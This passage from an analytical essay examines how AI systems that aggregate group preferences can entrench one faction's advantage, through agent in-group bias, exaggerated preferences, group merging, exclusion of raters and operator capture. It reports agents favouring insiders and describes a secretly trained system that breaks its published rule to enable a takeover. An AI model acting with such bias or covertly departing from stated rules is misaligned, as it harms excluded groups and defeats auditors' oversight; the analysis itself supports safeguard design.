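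Chen's scores give a rough idea of how large the bias could be. If an agent gives away all ten points and their value grows with the logarithm of the amount, a favouritism score of 3.3 means that the agent counts an insider twice as much as an outsider, which is where X and Y tie. After reading about groups that favoured themselves, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 5.74, which implies a ratio of about 3.7, so X would win. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.83, which implies a ratio of about 1.2, so Y would still win. Nobody has shown that agents carry such ratios from a points game into scoring policies, especially when their instructions state a rule.

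An even-handed record would be a sensible starting point for an agent that scores policies for everyone. For a delegate, conformity is a problem whether it favours insiders or outsiders. GPT-5.6 Terra gave outsiders 9 points more than insiders after seeing its own group do the same. A delegate that did this in a negotiation would fail the people it represents.

All of these agents were members of the groups themselves, not delegates acting for people. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) does compare AI advisers, coaches and delegates in negotiations between several parties, and *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) cites a preprint, *Partisan by proxy*, on how people's in-group favouritism biases the way they train AI. The agents in Anthropic's marketplace experiment represented real people, but those people were colleagues trading belongings, not members of rival groups.

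In a direct test, researchers would recruit people from groups with a real history, measure how much they care about one another, and have agents bargain for them over real money. The researchers would vary the group labels separately from the record of past behaviour, and compare each deal the agents made with what the people they represented would have accepted themselves. In a simpler test, researchers would give an agent the welfare figures for X and Y, an instruction to choose the higher total, and a long record of decisions that favoured A, then check whether it still chose Y.

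## How could such a system entrench one faction's advantage?

An agent that copies past decisions favouring one group carries that group's advantage into the next decision, even if nobody intends it. People can also deliberately preserve an advantage by misreporting what they want, redrawing the groups, changing whom the system counts or taking control of the system. Even without manipulation, an outcome that favours one group can strengthen that group before the next decision.

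### Exaggerated preferences

Simple addition rewards people for overstating how much they care about their own group. Suppose everyone gives each fellow member's welfare a weight of 0.05 and outsiders' welfare no weight. Policy Y then beats policy X by 1,300 to 1,273. If A's members report 0.06 instead, X wins by 1,450 to 1,442. B and C can exaggerate too, but they still lose if the highest weight allowed is 1 and everyone reports it. Each person's effective weight then equals the size of their group, and X wins by 19,000 to 18,400.

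Pretending to be hostile can also bring an advantage. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two possible answers. The first rater cares only about one quality of an answer, and the second only about another. One answer scores 0.5 on both qualities, while the other scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both raters are honest, a system that adds up their preferences chooses the balanced answer, by 1 to 0.75.

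Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike the second quality as much as the other rater likes it. These two preferences cancel out, so the system chooses by the first quality alone and picks the lopsided answer. The dishonest rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the honest rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. If the second quality is how well an answer serves another group, the first rater is pretending to wish that group harm.

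The researchers prove that raters can manipulate two existing training methods, the maximin method for chatbots and one that adds up the raters' rewards. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the second method's result almost arbitrarily bad.

Groups can also coordinate their lies, even under rules that favour agreement across divides. In simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, about 20 per cent of raters could stop the algorithm from publishing any helpful notes with a particular slant, without affecting other notes. *Gaming Consensus* describes an attack that promotes a note. The attackers' accounts first rate notes as if they belonged to people on different sides, then all support the same note, so opponents appear to agree.

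### What it costs to prevent lying

A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or 1 per cent with 100 raters. Their proof uses a theorem from voting theory, under which such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. The method loses almost all the welfare if everyone else disagrees with that rater, or if both options are bad.

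More is possible when every decision has only two options, as in the model by Wojtowicz and colleagues. A separate vote on each decision is then strategyproof, because a vote records which option someone prefers but not how strongly, so people cannot exaggerate the strength of their preferences. Letting a randomly chosen person make each decision is also strategyproof. In theory, choosing this way can lose almost all the welfare when a large majority slightly prefers one option and a few people strongly prefer the other. The loss was limited in the researchers' four sets of real preferences, which did not have this pattern. In the two-policy example, the loss would average 9 per cent of the total welfare under Y.

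Real raters are inconsistent, so even when they can only choose between two answers, they can exaggerate how much they have at stake by choosing the same one every time. In the earlier example where people chose more consistently when more was at stake, X won about 46 per cent of comparisons. If A's members chose X every time, X would win 62 per cent.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a partial solution that estimates each rater's preferences separately and then uses the median instead of the average. Someone whose preference is already above the median cannot raise the median by claiming a stronger preference. The method also makes cautious assumptions about preferences it cannot estimate precisely. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying falls by about half when the number of examples per rater quadruples. This guarantee holds only if the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour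 independently.

The researchers also show that the method approaches the highest possible total welfare as the numbers of raters and examples grow, but this depends on the median being close to the average. In the two-policy example, X is worth 1 unit more than Y to 60 people and 3 units less to 40. The average difference is −0.6, but the median is +1, so the median rule would choose X even if everyone were honest. Preventing exaggeration can therefore remove the information about how strongly people prefer each policy, which would have protected B and C.

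Developers could pay people to be honest instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes for questions with no correct answer to check against. Some pay people for giving the same answer as others, which would penalise C's members for honestly reporting an unpopular view. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

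### Merging and splitting groups

If a person's effective weight grows with the size of their group, groups can gain by merging. Suppose policy Z gives everyone in A and B 4.1 units and everyone in C nothing. If people give each fellow member a weight of 0.2, Y beats Z by 4,000 to 3,985. But if A and B merge and their members all give one another the same weight of 0.2, each of the 90 has an effective weight of 18.8, and Z wins by 6,937 to 6,880. If the system relies on what people report, A and B could get the same result by falsely claiming to care about each other.

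In a negotiation where every party can refuse a deal, a group may instead gain by splitting into several parties. When A, B and C each bargain as one party with a fallback of zero, Nash bargaining selects Y over X, with scores of 64 and 5. Each extra party that A's members form multiplies X's score by 5 but Y's by only 4. If A's members bargain as 13 separate parties, X wins.

Merging can backfire in a negotiation. If three people with equal bargaining power must agree how to divide 12 units, each gets 4. If two of them bargain as one party, each party gets 6, so the merged pair get 3 each. *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox* (Chae and Heidhues, 2001) finds that merging is unprofitable in pure bargaining, where nobody gains unless everyone agrees, but can be profitable in other negotiations.

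Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, traces the loss from merging to the number of proposals each side can make. When two people merge, they have one right to make proposals instead of two. In his example, merging lowers each partner's payoff from 1.135 to 1.125. If a coalition's chance of making the proposal is proportional to its size, each partner's payoff rises to 1.167. Adopting this rule would remove the penalty for merging, but would also give large groups more bargaining power.

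Weighted voting has similar problems, which Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) analyse in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*. Suppose three players have two votes each and a decision needs all six. Each player has a third of the power. If one of them splits into two players with one vote each, all four players have a veto, and the pair has half the power. But splitting can also reduce power. If one player has two votes, two others have one each, and a decision needs three votes, the largest player has two thirds of the power by a standard measure, but only half after splitting.

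The consultation platform Polis groups people by their votes, so nobody can just declare a new group. However, *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, reports that the number of groups depends partly on the software and on how many groups it is allowed to find. It also depends on the conversation's history, because each update starts from the previous grouping. An organiser who sets that limit, or a faction that votes early, might therefore influence which groups the system recognises.

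### Changing whom the system counts

Baum classifies manipulations by which part of the process they affect, and by whether they change the system's design or the society it measures. These are some of his examples:

| What changes | Through the design | Through society |
|---|---|---|
| Who has standing | Counting only allies | Killing rivals |
| How the system measures values | Asking loaded questions | Forcing rivals to assimilate |
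| How the system combines values | Drawing biased districts | None |

Manipulation that happened long before a system was built can still affect its results. Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas if colonisers had not committed genocide. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples tend to give more moral weight to nonhumans and future generations. A system that counts every living person equally therefore gives those values less influence than they would have had without the genocide.

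Baum worries that countries could attack one another to change whose values a powerful AI follows. If the AI also counted the values of digital minds, a faction could gain influence by copying the ones that agreed with it.

Excluding raters can also pass for quality control. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing careless raters can be justified, but a developer can also try several definitions of carelessness and keep the one that gives the preferred result.

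Even a system that maximises welfare can fail to protect a minority if a majority decides whose welfare counts. Suppose A's 60 members vote to exclude B. The total welfare of everyone else is 310 under X and 280 under Y, so the system switches to X.

*Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (Lageschulte and Nishimura, 2026) models votes of this kind. It represents people's views as points in space and uses a rule to turn the voters' positions into a group decision. Each person prefers decisions closer to their own position, so they vote to exclude others if doing so would move the decision toward that position.

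If views differ along a single line and the group always chooses the median position, no majority can gain by changing who votes. This does not help a minority much when the majority already gets what it wants. Suppose A has 60% of the voters and is at 0, B has 30% and is at 6, and C has 10% and is at 10. The median is 0, so A has no reason to exclude anyone. If the group used the average, the decision would be 2.8, and A could move it to 2 by excluding C and then to 0 by excluding B.

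When views differ along two or more lines, every reasonable rule is unstable for some populations. In one example, a society is divided between left and right, and a group of scientists wants action on an urgent new problem. If the scientists stay neutral between left and right, counting their votes moves the decision away from what everyone else wants, so everyone else votes to exclude them. To keep their vote, they have to ally with one side. C could face the same choice if it cared mainly about something that A and B both ignored. The model assumes that voters think only one step ahead, so people who feared being excluded next might behave differently.

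### When outcomes change the next decision

A temporary lead can also last because one decision affects the next. Suppose the system counts each person's welfare in proportion to what they received last time, perhaps because people with more resources have more time for consultations or can afford better agents. If the system chooses Y first, everyone keeps the same weight and Y keeps winning. If it chooses X first, even by mistake, each member of A then counts five times as much as anyone else, and X wins the next round by 1,540 to 1,360 and every round after that.

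Changes in population can have the same effect without any change in weights. If X let A's population more than double while B and C stayed the same size, X would produce a higher total than Y even with everyone counted equally. The system would then be following its rule correctly in a society that its earlier choices had created.

*Norms for Beneficial A.I* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2020) simulates how AI might change the balance between people who use it and people who don't. In its model, people play a series of games and see the payoffs imperfectly, but AI users have an agent that sees them exactly. Without regulation, purely selfish AI gave its users the biggest advantage. Some other designs benefited users without harming anyone else, but people would not have adopted them widely without outside regulation.

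People who care about their own group may also share power with fewer others. *Why do elites extend property rights* (Langtry, 2024) models an elite that has secure property and can take everyone else's. Outsiders will not work to produce more if they expect the elite to take it. The elite can solve this by giving property rights to more people. It must then split whatever it takes among more members, whereas a public good, such as a road, still benefits each member as much as before. Once the elite is large enough, its members prefer to spend the outsiders' resources on public goods, which gives outsiders a reason to work.

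Suppose the society has 100 people, and each unit spent on public goods gives everyone a benefit of 0.05. If the elite takes the unit instead, its members split it equally, so they prefer public goods once there are at least 20 of them. Now suppose elite members also give a weight of 0.5 to the average payoff of their own ethnic or religious group, which has 60 members. Many people in that group are outside the elite and would benefit from public goods, so the threshold falls to 15 under Langtry's formula. An elite that starts with 10 members then has to give rights to 5 more people instead of 10.

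In-group altruism makes an elite from a large group more likely to provide public goods, but it also reduces the number of people who gain property rights. These rights don't include the vote, but if an AI system inferred preferences from what people bought or owned, those without secure property could also have less influence over its next decision.

### Control by the operator

Whoever runs the system may be able to favor one faction without manipulating anyone's preferences. Baum points out that designers can choose whichever ethically defensible method is most likely to produce the result they want. In the two-policy example, a designer who wants X can choose majority voting and one who wants Y can choose maximin, and either can give respectable reasons. Baum compares the worst cases to authoritarian governments that hold sham elections to appear legitimate. Outsiders could also take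 control by hacking the system or deceiving its designers.

An operator could also publish a fair rule and secretly train the system to break it in a few important decisions. If the system controlled money, weapons or public services, those few decisions might put the operator permanently in charge.

Langtry's model, though not about AI, suggests why AI could make such a takeover easier to sustain. In the model, the elite shares rights because it benefits from other people's work. In the example without altruism, an elite of 10 shares them only if each outsider's work would produce at least 1.25 times what that person already has. If AI created wealth without the outsiders' work, the elite would have less reason to share. Governments have also depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. A faction whose AI systems could do those jobs would need fewer people to cooperate. Its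 values might then last because nobody else had the power to change them, which would be an extreme form of value lock-in.

### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to ask people for their preferences again at regular intervals. This keeps a system from relying on outdated answers, but it does not stop outcomes from reinforcing themselves. In the example where people count in proportion to what they last received, X would still win every year even if everyone answered honestly. The developer would also have to reset everyone to equal weight before each round. Fixing the dates in advance would help too, because an operator who could choose the date might wait for a dispute that made A more hostile to outsiders.

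Another safeguard is to limit the weight of large groups. *Community by Design* (2025) describes an approach, based on a 1946 proposal by Penrose, that gives larger groups more weight, but less than in proportion to their size. Gitcoin, a system for funding open-source software, uses a version of it. If each group's weight is the square root of its size, A gets 7.7, B gets 5.5 and C gets 3.2, so B and C together can outvote A. But if A splits into two groups of 30, they get 11 between them and X wins.

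A limit on each person's effective weight is harder to evade. If everyone's effective weight is exactly 1, merging groups or exaggerating concern for fellow members makes no difference, and Y beats both X and Z. This amounts to counting only each person's own welfare, so people could still exaggerate how much they personally stand to gain.

Publishing the rules lets people check them but also helps anyone who wants to manipulate the result. Committing to the rules before anyone answers can reduce this problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when a randomly chosen person makes each decision, nobody gains by lying, even if they don't know their chance of being chosen, as long as the designer sets these chances before seeing the answers. Committing early also prevents operators from trying several rules and announcing only the one that gives the result they want.

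Outside auditors could then repeat the calculation. *It Takes Three to Converse* did something similar for 112 Polis conversations, recomputing the number of groups from each one's final state. Auditors could also measure how much the result depends on each group. *Quantifying and Mitigating Consensus Disparity in Social and Information Networks* (2025) argues that this matters because people can appear to be in moderate agreement when one group dominates the outcome.

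Auditors might also search for lies that would benefit whoever tells them. An and Du (2026) report in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that, in auctions designed by machine learning, a poor search can miss profitable lies and make the auction look safer than it is. Auditors would also have to test the AI system itself, since it might not follow the published rule.

None of this helps B if A can vote to exclude it, so some protections have to be ones that a majority can't remove. Requiring a two-thirds vote would stop A's 60 members from excluding anyone on their own, but A and B together could still exclude C. A rule that no group can lose its standing without its consent would prevent both.

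Permanent rules can also preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote them. If the founders of a democracy had permanently limited the vote to men, persuading men to share it would not have been enough. Baum treats the campaign for women's suffrage as an example of good manipulation, because it improved the rule about who has a say. A system that blocked every change to its electorate would also block changes like this.

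One safeguard is to make it easier to add members than to remove them. Langtry's model relies on this, because extending property rights changes the elite's behaviour only if the elite cannot take those rights back. But if adding members were too easy, a faction could create digital minds to outvote everyone else. An independent body would therefore have to check new members, and a faction could try to capture that body too.

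Baum suggests combining people's values with a separate ethical standard. For example, a system could mainly maximise people's experienced welfare and follow their combined values only where doing so would not significantly reduce that welfare. This would protect B and C from X, but designers would have to decide how to measure welfare, and a mistake in the measure could be hard to correct.

It is therefore safer to make only a few protections permanent, such as everyone's standing and a minimum level of welfare. A guarantee of 2 units each would rule out both X and Z but leave people free to choose any policy that met the minimum, including ones the designers never considered.
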